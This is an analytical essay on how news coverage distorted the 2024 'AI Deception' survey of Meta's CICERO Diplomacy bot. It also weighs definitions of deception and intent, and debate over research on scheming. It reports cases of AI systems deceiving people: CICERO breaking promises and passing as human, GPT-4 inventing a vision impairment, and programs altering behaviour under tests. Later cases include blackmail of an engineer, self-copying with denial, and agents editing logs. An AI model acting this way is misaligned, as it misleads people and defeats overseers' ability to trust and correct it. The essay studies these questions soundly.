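Most of the strong language in the headlines came from the researchers who wrote the survey. In 2023 Simon Goldstein and Peter Park wrote in The Conversation, under the subheading "AI learns to lie", that Meta's system had turned out to be "a master of deception". Park used the phrase again in a press release in May 2024, and the Guardian, the New York Post and Live Science all printed it. Reporters then added some mistakes. But CICERO made a good story mainly because Meta had called it honest, when people would normally expect a Diplomacy player to lie.

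### From the definition to the press release

In the preprint of *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues admit that it is hard to discuss deception in AI systems "without psychologizing them". They therefore define deception by behaviour and leave open whether a system has goals. Cell Press, which publishes *Patterns*, left this definition out of its press release. The copy printed in Scimex's *Byte-size lies* explains learned deception only by saying that AI systems "systematically learn to manipulate others".

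Park said in the release that deception arises because a deceptive strategy "turned out to be the best way to perform well" at a system's training task. This is a claim about what the training rewarded, and it could be true of a system with no aims of its own. He then added, "Deception helps them achieve their goals." People often switch between these two ways of talking, usually without harm, but here the second sentence presupposed that the systems have goals, an assumption the survey's definition had deliberately avoided.

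Cell Press also wrote that CICERO "didn't play fair" and that it may seem harmless if AI systems "cheat at games". CICERO did not cheat, because the rules of Diplomacy allow lying.

The release stressed that even systems trained to be honest had learned to deceive. Of the game-playing systems, this was true only of CICERO, since nobody had tried to make Pluribus honest about its cards. Scimex, an Australian service that summarises research for journalists, nevertheless used the plural, writing that AIs "such as Meta's" had learned to be masters of deception. It joked that it was probably best not to give them the nuclear codes.

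Mike Lewis's tweet about backstabbing also changed as people repeated it. The preprint had already left out his warning that CICERO sometimes changed its mind, and had presented the rest as being about attacking allies. Cell Press called them "human allies". In MIT Technology Review, Williams added that CICERO would not backstab them "in order to succeed". By then, a remark about whether CICERO's messages matched its current plans had become a promise of loyalty. The missing half was easy to find, because Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* had quoted both parts when Meta announced the system.

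### Six reports

Reporters wrote quite different stories from this material. Hannah Devlin covered the survey for the Guardian's website, and FinTech Weekly reproduced her article in *Is AI lying to me?*. The New York Post published *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans*, and Live Science published *'Master of deception'*. Hillel Aron wrote *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?* for Courthouse News, an American legal news service. The table compares these four with the stories by AFP and Williams.

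| Report | Cases near the top | Does it mention that Diplomacy players break their word? | Outside expert | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | CICERO; GPT-4 hiring a person to solve a robot test | No, only that alliances are key | None | Yes |
| The Guardian | Double-crossing, bluffing, a changed result in a safety test | Yes, quoting Park | Anthony Cohn, University of Leeds | Yes |
| Williams | CICERO, then AlphaStar and Pluribus | No | Harry Law, University of Cambridge | Yes, at most length |
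| New York Post | CICERO | No | None | Asked for comment |
| Live Science | CICERO | In passing: players "form and break military pacts" | Simon Bain, head of a data-analytics company | None |
| Aron | CICERO | Yes, quoting Park | None | None |

AFP probably reached the most readers, because newspapers around the world print its stories. The Jakarta Post and the Taipei Times (2024) both ran its report two days later. The report's opening line about AI "going rogue" was also the most alarming of the six. AFP seems to have relied partly on the older preprint, since it wrote that CICERO had promised England "protection". In the version that *Patterns* published the same day as AFP's report, CICERO promised to support an English move into Belgium.

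The Guardian and Aron mentioned betrayal because Park had raised it as grounds for suspicion. He told Courthouse News that players gain an advantage "by betraying your allies at pivotal moments", so he doubted that a program in the top 10% could have been largely honest. His argument was a good reason to check the game records but not much of a reason to expect a particular answer, since a program can also win by choosing better moves, as CICERO apparently did.

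None of the outside experts in these reports questioned whether CICERO had deceived anyone. Law came closest to the problem with the evidence when he told Williams that the survey was good research "for showing that deception is possible", and that the next step was to find out how likely harm was. Cohn called the survey "timely and welcome", but told the Guardian that deceit can sometimes be desirable in an AI system, for example when honesty would hurt someone's feelings.

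None of the six reports quoted Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, whose more sceptical comments were available on the day in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024). He objected to words such as "betrayal" and said that AI systems have no concept of deception and no intention to deceive. He pointed out that backstabbing is as normal in Diplomacy as bluffing is in poker. He thought the important thing was that people playing against an AI should know it can bluff them.

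### Four claims that need correcting

The most damaging claim was that CICERO won by lying. The New York Post attributed this to Park, and one republished copy of its story has the headline *Meta's AI system 'Cicero' beats humans in game of Diplomacy by lying*. In the press release, Park had made the weaker claim that CICERO both lied and won, saying that Meta "failed to train its AI to win honestly". But the stronger claim had already appeared in the survey's preprint. According to a caption there, "repeated deception" helped CICERO to an overwhelming victory in one game. Neither the survey nor the Post had evidence of how CICERO would have done if it had kept its word, and the study that came out the next month attributed CICERO's success to its strategy.

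Meta's researchers had told reporters the opposite in 2022. Noam Brown said in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that early versions of the bot were more deceptive and did quite poorly. Meta's published experiments don't support his claim either, so a careful reporter in 2024 would have left open whether deception helped the bot play.

A second mistake was to credit the deception to language models. Live Science wrote in its subheading that large language models had "mastered the art of deception" in games against humans. CICERO did include a language model, but its planner chose the moves, and neither Pluribus nor AlphaStar was a language model. The survey may have caused some of this confusion. A sentence that Aron quotes from the journal version credits "large language models and other AI systems" with manipulation, flattery and cheating in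 safety tests, without specifying which systems did what. By 2024 most people knew language models through ChatGPT, so a reader of Live Science could reasonably have concluded that the chatbot they used for work had beaten people at poker by bluffing.

In June 2024, the technology news site Futurism went further, calling CICERO a large language model that got ahead by "fibbing" and adding that it seemed to have learned to lie more as people used it. Park and colleagues describe no such increase. They read records of finished games and did not measure whether CICERO's honesty changed over time.

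The third claim was that an AI had changed its behaviour to get through a safety test. In the second paragraph of the Guardian article, Devlin wrote that one system had altered its behaviour in "mock safety tests" and that auditors might be lulled into a false sense of security. The systems were the self-copying programs from digital evolution, and the test measured how fast they copied themselves. Devlin explained further down that these were "AI organisms in a digital simulator", but the earlier reference to auditors had already led readers to picture a safety audit.

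The press release encouraged this picture. Right after describing the organisms, Cell Press quoted Park on how a deceptive AI could mislead people by cheating tests imposed by "human developers and regulators". Park was talking about what might happen, and no regulator had taken part in the experiment. Goldstein and Park had been more careful in The Conversation, where they wrote that the programs played dead because of "a goal to survive, rather than a goal to deceive". Cell Press did not include this explanation, which would have helped readers even though it probably still credits the programs with too much.

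Finally, several outlets presented the survey as the work of MIT. The Post cited "experts at MIT", the Guardian credited "MIT researchers", and MIT News repeated the Guardian's description on the university's own site. Only one of the five authors, Park, was at MIT, although its physics department helped fund the work. The other four had positions at the Center for AI Safety. Aron reported more accurately that Park's collaborators were in San Francisco and Australia.

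This slip matters a little more than most because the Center exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and readers might have wanted to know that. The Center's purpose doesn't make the findings wrong, and the people who had called CICERO honest also had an interest, since they had built it. But several reports made the dispute look like one between a company and a disinterested university.

### Meta's reply

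Meta sent much the same statement to AFP, the Guardian and MIT Technology Review. In it, Meta called CICERO "purely a research project" and said that the models could only play Diplomacy and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. Williams also printed a sentence saying Meta had released the project's materials under a noncommercial licence. AFP wrote that Meta "did not contest" the claim of deception, while Williams wrote that it "neither confirmed nor denied" it. Williams's wording is probably more accurate, because the statement doesn't address the claim.

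It was a strange reply, since Meta had a better one. Its researchers could have said that CICERO was built to say what it currently planned, that they had warned in 2022 that it changed its plans, and that everyone who plays Diplomacy expects broken promises. That would not have answered every example in the survey, such as the girlfriend message, but it would have told readers what the disagreement was about. Instead, readers could easily take Meta's silence on these points for an admission.

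The statement was also much more modest than Meta's publicity in 2022. Meta AI (2022) acknowledged in its announcement that CICERO could only play Diplomacy, but described its technology as "relevant to many real world applications", such as assistants that teach people new skills. Brown suggested in The Washington Post's *Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game* (2022) that the technology could improve personal assistants and virtual characters. Meta had therefore raised the subject of CICERO's relevance outside the game before critics asked what its deception might mean there.

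### What the honesty claim did to the story

In 2022 and 2023, journalists disagreed about whether CICERO was honest, although they mostly relied on the same paper and the same few researchers. The Washington Post credited it with skills of "negotiation, trickery and forethought". Other headlines described it as using deceit, including Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*. A news story that the University of Southern California reposted as USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022) said the agent had "learned to balance deception and honesty" on its own.

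An AI researcher wrote in The Conversation in 2022 that CICERO "always plays straight". Vice wrote in 2023 that "Cicero does not lie" and reported that its makers had intentionally removed its ability to do so.

Brown had told Popular Science that "deception exists on a spectrum" and that the filters removed only "the most extreme forms", which is consistent with both versions. The bot would still "strategically leave out information", for instance about an attack it was planning. A reader who saw only this interview in 2022 would not have been very surprised by the survey. Park and colleagues' main contribution was to print particular exchanges and argue that one was planned in advance.

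The researcher in The Conversation also noticed that the honesty claim implied a weakness, since opponents who knew that CICERO would never betray them could take advantage of it. He suggested that it had escaped this because it played anonymously. This might have led him to wonder whether a program that did so well could really be keeping all its agreements. Park did wonder, and described Meta's language to the Guardian as "very rosy".

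The claim that CICERO was honest gave Park a reason to investigate and gave reporters a story. Without that claim, the North Sea exchange would have been an ordinary betrayal, of the kind the game's own rulebook uses to teach beginners. Instead, it showed Meta's product contradicting what Meta had said about it. In the Language Log post *AI deception?*, the linguist Mark Liberman pointed out that people had been writing programs to play poker and bridge for decades, and that "no one anthropomorphized those programs in the same way." Two likely reasons are that those programs did not chat in English and that nobody advertised them as honest.

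Daniel Chávez Heras, a lecturer at King's College London, thought the survey had missed the role of the people who set these systems' goals. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain, he asked who was more deceptive, a system trained to excel at such games or the company that had assured the public the system would win without lying. He thought the systems were doing what they were supposed to do, so he was surprised only that their designers had not expected deceit.

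### Was it fair to Meta?

It was mostly fair to hold Meta to its own words, because the company had used CICERO's honesty as a selling point. Its promotional video called the system "fundamentally honest", and Meta AI's project page advertised two expert players discussing its strength "through its use of honesty". Meta also had the game records and could have counted CICERO's broken agreements before anyone else did. Outsiders went through those records and found examples the paper had not mentioned. These findings were worth reporting, and it was right for the public to hear that a serious attempt to build an honest negotiator had partly failed.

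The coverage was less fair about what Meta had promised. The *Science* paper said "largely honest", which is compatible with a handful of lies in 40 games. Meta AI's main announcement did not mention honesty, and warned that CICERO "sometimes generates inconsistent dialogue". Courthouse News wrote that, if Park was right, it was unclear whether Meta had lied or CICERO had started being dishonest on its own. Another possibility fits the record better, which is that Meta had built in a narrow kind of honesty, about current plans, and then described it in words that most people would take to mean much more.

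None of the six reports gave figures for how often CICERO broke its word, because nobody had yet published any, though they could have mentioned that the figures were missing. The Post quoted Park's word "systematically", which suggested a rate that he did not have.

The six reports also overlooked a deception by Meta itself. Popular Science had reported in 2022 that Meta told the players in its league only afterwards that one of their opponents was a bot. The Guardian did report CICERO's claim to be on the phone with a girlfriend, and its subheading mentioned systems "pretending to be human", but it did not say that Meta had chosen to pass CICERO off as a person. Meta was responsible for that choice whether or not an AI can intend to deceive. The episode would also have been a good illustration of the "bot-or-not" laws that the survey recommends, which would require companies to disclose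 when a person is dealing with a machine.

### What became of the story

Corrections seem to have been rare. More than ten months after publication, the Guardian's article still credited the analysis to MIT researchers. Most of the other problems were matters of emphasis, which newspapers do not usually correct.

The June 2024 study, which found that CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did, got far less attention. The University of Southern California covered it that August in the article by Lee, who wrote that "humans, however, lead the way in lying." A blog post, *Study Questions AI’s Communication Prowess*, gave much the same account, but apparently reworded one of the researchers' quotations. Both accounts also exaggerated. They reported that restricting CICERO's messages had made little difference to its success and concluded that negotiation hardly mattered, without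 mentioning that CICERO had been playing against copies of itself in those tests.

By 2025 journalists had found newer examples for the same headline. *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), another AFP story, began with Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailing an engineer in a test. The version in ScienceAlert quotes Goldstein, one of the survey's authors, and reports that OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself to outside servers and denied it when caught.

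The examples from 2026 are more serious still. *AI's original sin is written into its training* (Olson, 2026) described an Anthropic model that invented fake identities to win the trust of software developers while trying to slip malicious code into their project. *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into private data on the website Hugging Face during a test and then tried to edit the logs of their actions. Unlike players betrayed in Diplomacy, the people on the other side had not agreed to a game in which they could be fooled.

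Coverage of newer examples still shows the old confusion about intent. The subheading of Santos Paulo's article says that AI models are starting to "lie on purpose". But later in the article, Peta Masters, who studies deception and AI at King's College London, warns against treating the models "as if they're thinking".

The CICERO story still appears occasionally, in much the same form as in May 2024. In August 2026, Cross retold it in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, for companies thinking of using AI to negotiate contracts. Cross wrote that CICERO reached the top 10% partly by making commitments it never intended to keep, while human players understand that trust has value beyond a single game. The contrast is partly fair, because CICERO's planner took little account of how a betrayal would affect a relationship. But Cross did not mention the 2024 study, in which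 people broke commitments at a higher rate than CICERO did.

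## Does deception in a game show misaligned intent?

Cross's line about commitments CICERO never intended to keep echoes the survey's own authors. In their summary for LessWrong, Park and colleagues used almost the same words about the North Sea plot, and wrote of Meta's statements about honesty that "these claims are false". Their definition of deception doesn't require any intention. But intention was what made the headlines alarming, and getting from a misled Diplomacy player to a machine with bad aims takes several steps:

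1. The system caused a false belief.
2. Its training rewarded it for doing so.
3. The system aimed at the false belief, or at what the other player would do because of it.
4. That aim conflicts with what its developers wanted.
5. The aim would persist outside the game.

Pluribus, the poker program, passes the first three steps under a fairly loose definition of an aim, but fails the fourth because its designers wanted it to bluff. CICERO is harder to classify because it clearly misled people, but its training never rewarded lying and the evidence that it aimed to mislead anyone is mixed. It went against Meta's wishes mostly because two things Meta wanted were in conflict. Each program can only play its own game, so the last step only makes sense for more general systems.

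### What training rewarded

With Pluribus, the link between training and misleading people is direct. Self-play reinforced the bluffs that won pots.

CICERO's training didn't teach it to deceive, because its self-play games contained no messages. This casts doubt on the word "learn" in the preprint of *AI Deception*, which concludes from CICERO that even when people try to build honest systems, "they can still unexpectedly learn to deceive".

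Part of CICERO did select messages for their effects, though. Brown and colleagues write that the filter that removed strategically poor messages chose messages that would "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent", meaning that the other player would give orders that suited CICERO. The researchers wrote this preference into the program. A system can therefore search for a useful message while it plays, and may find a misleading one, even if its training never favoured misleading anyone. So what CICERO was aiming at is a separate question from what its training favoured.

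### A test for aims

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for intention that works on programs as well as people. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended the payment. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still have a reason to start the fire, because he wants the money. He therefore didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would destroy it.

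The test also covers the steps toward a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. This matters for CICERO because the worry is that it used other players' false beliefs to win, and nobody suggests that it valued those beliefs for their own sake.

Pluribus passes this test easily. Suppose it bets 100 chips on a worthless hand, with 100 in the pot, and the opponent folds. If the opponent had been certain to give up the pot after a check too, checking would have won the same 100 chips. Pluribus therefore bet to make the opponent fold.

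To apply the test to the North Sea plot, suppose that the English fleet had been certain to leave for Belgium whatever France wrote. Would CICERO still have had a reason to promise its support? Different parts of the program give different answers:

- The filter for strategically poor messages compared candidates by how the recipient would respond. With England's response fixed, the candidates would all have scored about the same, and the filter would have dropped none of them. So to the extent that the filter shaped the promise, CICERO intended England's move. But the filter dropped relatively few messages, so it may have played no part.
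- The planner chose which English move to suggest, from a list of plausible ones, by its value to CICERO. This also suggests that CICERO was aiming at England's move.
- The language model wrote the candidates by imitating people. It would presumably have gone on writing friendly offers of support to England even if they made no difference, because it had no means of noticing that they made none.

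CICERO also used what its victims didn't know. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that it predicted each player's orders from its own conversation with that player. If it was arranging an attack with an ally, it had to account for the target not knowing about the plan when predicting the target's orders. In the North Sea case, it would have predicted England's orders from the friendly messages England had received, not the ones sent to Germany.

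This is good evidence that CICERO exploited England's false belief, but weaker evidence that it set out to create one. One could test this by rerunning the position with England's orders fixed and checking whether CICERO's messages change, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The result would also need careful interpretation, because Ward and colleagues' proof that behaviour reveals an agent's reasons assumes that the agent adapts optimally to each altered situation, and CICERO's language model hardly adapted at all.

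### Rival definitions of deception

A clear answer about aims still wouldn't settle whether CICERO deceived England, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what deception is.

The traditional philosophical account starts with the speaker's state of mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon separates what lying and deceiving are from whether they are wrong. On the most common definition he describes, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Mahon adds that nobody can lie by omission. By this account, neither Pluribus's bets, which are not statements, nor CICERO's silences before an attack are lies.

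According to *Lying and Deception*, the standard definition of lying also requires an intent to deceive, although several philosophers now reject that condition. The preprint of *AI Deception* quotes one of them, Roy Sorensen, who holds that lying is "just asserting what one does not believe". Taken literally, this would make everything asserted by a program with no beliefs a lie, even the true statements.

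Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan emphasize trust. In their 1977 account, to assert something is to state it in conditions that the speaker believes entitle the listener to take it as the speaker's real view. Most private promises between allies in Diplomacy probably meet this standard, because players act on them and the game would hardly work otherwise. This isn't obvious, though, since all players know that promises aren't binding.

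Wongkamjan and colleagues cite the same article for the idea that deception means saying something to change another person's belief. In practice they use a looser standard, since they count broken commitments regardless of intent.

### The formal definition

Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues tried to keep the traditional idea of intent while making it testable, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their definition. A system S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

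1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Intention here means much the same as in the garage example. Belief is also defined by behaviour, so an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

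If a weak signaller retreats, it reveals that it is weak, so the opponent attacks and the signaller scores 1. If it defends, as a strong signaller would, the opponent holds off and the signaller scores 2, so it defends. It does this to prevent the attack, because it would have retreated and scored 3 if the opponent had been certain to hold off anyway. The opponent acts as though the signaller is strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. All three conditions hold, so the weak signaller deceives its opponent.

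The opponent in this example is right to hold off, because nine out of ten signallers that defend really are strong. A good poker bluff has the same structure, and the formal definition also counts it as deception if it works. When Pluribus bets on a weak hand and an opponent folds, Pluribus has deceived them, even if they know exactly how often it bluffs. If the opponent calls, there is no deception. On this definition, a system can deceive people on purpose without doing anything its designers or opponents would object to.

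In the North Sea plot, the relevant proposition is that France will support England's move to Belgium. England very probably believed this, since a player who knew France was about to attack would have had little reason to leave the North Sea. The filter and the choice of suggested move are some evidence that the condition about intention is met.

The condition that CICERO did not believe its own promise is the hardest to judge. It holds if CICERO was already planning the attack when it wrote to England, but not if CICERO changed its plan afterwards. This problem doesn't arise in Sahbane and colleagues' games, which have a single step, but CICERO made about 18 plans in a turn. If we instead treat the whole turn as one decision, made up of the promise and the final order, CICERO counts as deceptive because that decision included the attack. This fits England's experience better, but it uses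 "believe" in a much looser sense.

| Definition | The North Sea promise | The girlfriend message | A bluff that makes an opponent fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Deception*: systematic false beliefs, for an outcome other than the truth | Yes, if it belongs to a pattern | Doubtful, because imitation explains it | Yes, if single hands count |
| Traditional lie: a statement the speaker thinks false, made so that the listener will believe it | Only if CICERO was planning the attack when it wrote | No sign that CICERO had any belief on the matter | No, because a bet states nothing |
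| Formal definition: the three conditions above | Probably, depending on which moment counts | Probably not, because nothing suggests that it aimed at a decision | Yes |

### Did CICERO have beliefs and goals?

All but the first of these definitions require a system to have beliefs in some sense. Park and colleagues wrote an appendix for readers who doubt that any AI system does. They rely mainly on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. They point out that mammals and octopuses both feel pain, although their brains have very different structures.

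Park and colleagues quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom wanting something means being inclined to do what would probably achieve it if one's beliefs were correct. On theories like this, we should attribute beliefs and desires to a system when they do a lot to explain its behaviour. Park and colleagues apply this to CICERO's girlfriend message, but imitation explains that message better.

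CICERO's planner is a much stronger example. It gave orders that would score well if its predictions about the other players were right. This is close to Stalnaker's description, and a functionalist could reasonably say that CICERO wanted to win. But Meta intended it to want that, and wanting to win is not by itself evidence that CICERO also had a separate desire to mislead people.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that stricter theories exist. Jerry Fodor's theory requires internal states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that largely follow common-sense psychology. CICERO's intents meet the first two requirements fairly well, because an observer can compare them with the orders it gave and because they shaped its messages. They meet the third poorly, because a person's intentions normally last longer than 16 seconds.

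Some critics say language models only play roles, and others say the models predict words without understanding them. Park and colleagues answer that a system can still learn to adopt deceptive roles or predict deceptive words, and that people form false beliefs either way.

This is a good answer if the question is whether to protect people from false statements, but it doesn't tell us what a system will do once its developers have blocked one way of misleading people. The difference between a mistake and an aim matters here, because a system that misled people by accident should improve, while one that was aiming to mislead them might look for another way.

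### A gap in the specification or a hidden aim

The best reason to worry about CICERO is that Meta's researchers tried hard to build an honest system, announced that they had largely succeeded, and missed counterexamples in their own game records. This is a concern whether or not CICERO has intentions. Broken promises are unusually easy to find in a board game, because every promise and order is recorded. Developers who miss them there will probably miss more in a business negotiation, where much of the evidence is unavailable.

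The main problem was that Meta advertised more honesty than it specified. CICERO was designed to send messages that matched its current plan, but little in the design made it keep its word afterwards. When it dropped an agreement for a better attack, it was working as designed. The few messages that contradicted its current plan were a different kind of failure, because the filters were supposed to catch them and didn't.

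Someone could still argue that CICERO's aims were misaligned. Meta wanted CICERO to win and to be honest. If CICERO used England's false belief as a step towards winning, then by the reasoning of the coffee robot it intended that step, and Meta had said that it didn't want CICERO to win that way. This seems a fair but mild use of "misaligned". It describes a system that pursued one of its developers' aims at the expense of another, when the developers had chosen how to weigh the two.

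A hidden aim would be a purpose that the developers never gave the system and that it conceals from them. Nothing known about CICERO suggests it had one. Its inputs covered the board, the conversations, the players' ratings and the game settings. None of these represented Meta's researchers or the possibility that they might correct it, so it had no way to hide anything from them in particular. Meta's team could also inspect its plans, and had watched them.

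If CICERO broke promises because of a gap in its specification, it should break fewer once the researchers give more weight to past conversations or forbid orders that contradict a promise. If it was aiming to mislead people, it might instead switch to vaguer promises or well-timed silences. Even that would be weak evidence of an aim to mislead, because a filter that favours useful messages could produce the same shift if CICERO aimed only to win.

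But a tighter specification is hard to write. Sahbane and colleagues tried two approaches in their toy games. One trained the system as if it could not influence the other player's decision. This worked in the war game, but the system learned nothing in a second game, where it could score only by influencing the other player. Diplomacy is like the second game. The other approach checked each whole policy against the definition of deception and rejected the deceptive ones. It produced honest play in both games, but it had to examine every possible situation, which Sahbane and colleagues warn may become intractable in larger problems. CICERO's filters checked one message at a time, which was practical but could not catch a promise that became false two minutes later.

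### What the players had agreed to

Mahon separates the definition of deception from its morality, which is useful here because CICERO may have deceived England without wronging anyone. People who play Diplomacy accept that others may betray them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues, who counted CICERO's broken commitments, go further and call deception and betrayal necessary for "mastering and enjoying" the game. They list CICERO's "difficulty with deception and persuasion" among its limitations. They thought it was not deceptive enough to have mastered the game, while the survey presents it as too deceptive.

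Deception is also weaker evidence of a system's aims when the other players have agreed to a game that allows it. If a friend lies to you in Diplomacy, you don't conclude that they are dishonest elsewhere, because lying is part of the game. The same applies to Pluribus, whose opponents had agreed to play poker against a program. A lie that the rules forbid would be stronger evidence about the player.

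But players agree only to what happens within the game, and CICERO's pretence of being a person falls outside it. Few would complain if a human player lied about being on the phone with a girlfriend, since Diplomacy players may say anything they like and people often invent excuses for their absences. CICERO's message, though, also implied that a person had written it. People rely on the assumption that the other players are human when they decide whether to join a game, before any negotiation begins.

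The website's general notice does little to fix this. It told users that they could play against AI agents in certain game modes, so a reader might well conclude that the other modes had none. Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message during the games suggested that a player thought they were facing a machine, though one player voiced a suspicion in chat afterwards.

Passing as human was probably CICERO's most objectionable deception, but it is no evidence of misaligned intent, because Meta wanted CICERO to do it.

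Brown and colleagues note that making an AI system follow someone's intentions can be undesirable, because people sometimes intend harm, and they mention fraud as one possible misuse of their own methods. They discuss several safeguards, including requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings. They didn't apply this requirement to their own experiment, which was neither commercial nor political.

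### The case against talking about intent

Some researchers think that the field should be much slower to use words such as "intend" about AI. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, make this case in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They criticize research on "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues misaligned goals, and compare that research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

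Those projects produced memorable anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues say that researchers studying AI scheming repeat several of the old mistakes. These researchers rely on striking examples, often lack control conditions, do not say clearly what would count as evidence, and describe their results in language that assumes the AI has a mind.

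The survey's handful of CICERO exchanges is open to much of this criticism. The 2024 study relied on counting, much as Terrace did. But while Terrace's count undermined the claim that Nim used language, the count for CICERO confirmed that it broke commitments, though it changed how unusual this looked next to the human players.

Summerfield and colleagues also propose that "deception" should mean misleading someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. If researchers can't establish both, they should be careful with the word. CICERO is unusual because researchers could establish both by comparing a message with the plan the program held when it wrote it. The survey instead based its argument on the order of the messages.

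They also argue that an accomplished actor can play a gangster convincingly, and even improvise new scenes, without showing how he or she behaves offstage. Park and colleagues had replied to a similar point that deceptive roles still do harm. Both arguments can be right, because the harm depends on what the system says in its role, while predicting its behaviour elsewhere depends on whether the role carries over.

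One reply that Summerfield and colleagues anticipate is that a single example is enough if you are worried about the worst case. They answer that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, it might be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of calls would show which. This answer works well against the survey's claims of premeditation, but less well against its more modest claim that Meta had described CICERO too generously, because a few clear examples are enough to show that.

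A second reply is that we should accept weaker evidence because the stakes are so high. Summerfield and colleagues object that a conclusion's importance doesn't make it more likely to be true, and that unreliable work damages the field's credibility. They are right about whether to believe the conclusion, but people often take sensible precautions against things they think unlikely, and much of the survey is an argument for precautions.

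A third argument is that a system capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues agree that there is some risk, but think it is very different from the risk posed by a system that does tend to scheme, because you can tell a fully compliant system what to do. CICERO's behavior suggests that this is a little optimistic, since it largely did what it was designed to do and still misled people in ways its developers hadn't wanted or noticed.

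Ward and colleagues agree that ascribing intentions to machines is contentious, and note that other researchers avoid it with phrases such as "as if it were pursuing an incentive". But they think that a definition that experimenters can test makes this caution unnecessary. Summerfield and colleagues themselves single out the formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* as careful work. The two groups seem to disagree more about how much evidence a claim of intent needs than about whether anyone should ever make one.

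The critique also dates from July 2025. One of its main objections was that experimenters had written elaborate fictional scenarios that invited bad behaviour. That objection applies less to the incidents of 2026, in which models deceived people who were not part of any fiction, or broke into their systems.

### Whether all deception is equally serious

The assumption that any deception by an AI is a scandal may have hurt the debate over CICERO. A company that expects that reaction has a reason to describe a betrayal in a board game as a change of mind, instead of saying that its program sometimes misleads people, as good players do. The euphemism does little harm in Diplomacy, but a company that gets used to explaining deception away for fear of scandal may do the same when the stakes are higher, which would make deception harder to detect.

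The survey's proposals could add to this pressure. The preprint of *AI Deception* recommends that regulators treat both special-use systems and language models capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks, keep records and ensure human oversight, among other duties. Read literally, the recommendation covers a poker program, so its developer would have a strong incentive to argue that a bluff isn't deception.

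The survey's standard for an honest commitment is also too strict, because it makes no exception for someone who changes plans for a good reason and gives fair warning. Such a person may be unreliable, but few people would call them dishonest. CICERO gave no warnings, so the survey's verdict on it would probably be the same under a more lenient standard.

There is no direct evidence that fear of a scandal influenced Meta, whose researchers had been fairly open about CICERO's changes of plan. Sorting deceptions by seriousness also has a drawback, because developers would often do the sorting and could usually find a reason to put their own system in the mildest category.

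## Does deception carry over from games to other tasks?

A developer who wanted the mildest category would probably pick games, since nobody outside the game is worse off when England loses Belgium. Park had an answer to this in the press release of May 2024, where he warned that deception in games can lead to "breakthroughs in deceptive AI capabilities". That could happen in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence:

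- A program that learned to deceive in a game might deceive people somewhere else.
- Developers might reuse its methods in other systems.
- A general-purpose model that deceives in games might carry the habit into other work.

CICERO and Pluribus can't deceive anyone elsewhere, because each can only play its own game.

Developers could reuse the methods outside games. Meta's 2017 negotiation programs and CICERO both chose messages partly by predicting how the other person would respond, and a program that sold insurance could do the same. It could rank its messages by how likely each was to get a signature, and a misleading one might score best.

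But the same methods can also help detect lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues built their 2025 lie detector on CICERO's estimates of how strong a position is. Language models can now play Diplomacy, and break promises while playing, without CICERO's planner or any special training, so their ability to deceive doesn't seem to depend on any breakthrough CICERO may have made.

So the concern depends mostly on the possibility that a general-purpose model carries deception from one setting to another. The survey had some evidence about such models, but very little of it was about this kind of transfer.

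### The survey's language models

The best-known case in *AI Deception* comes from a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The testers asked GPT-4 to hire a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 made up a vision impairment.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that a human evaluator gave GPT-4 several hints when it got stuck, but they say that nobody suggested lying and that GPT-4 came up with the excuse through its own reasoning. GPT-4 apparently couldn't have completed the whole task without the hints, but they don't account for the lie. This is still a single anecdote, and the lie had no connection with any game.

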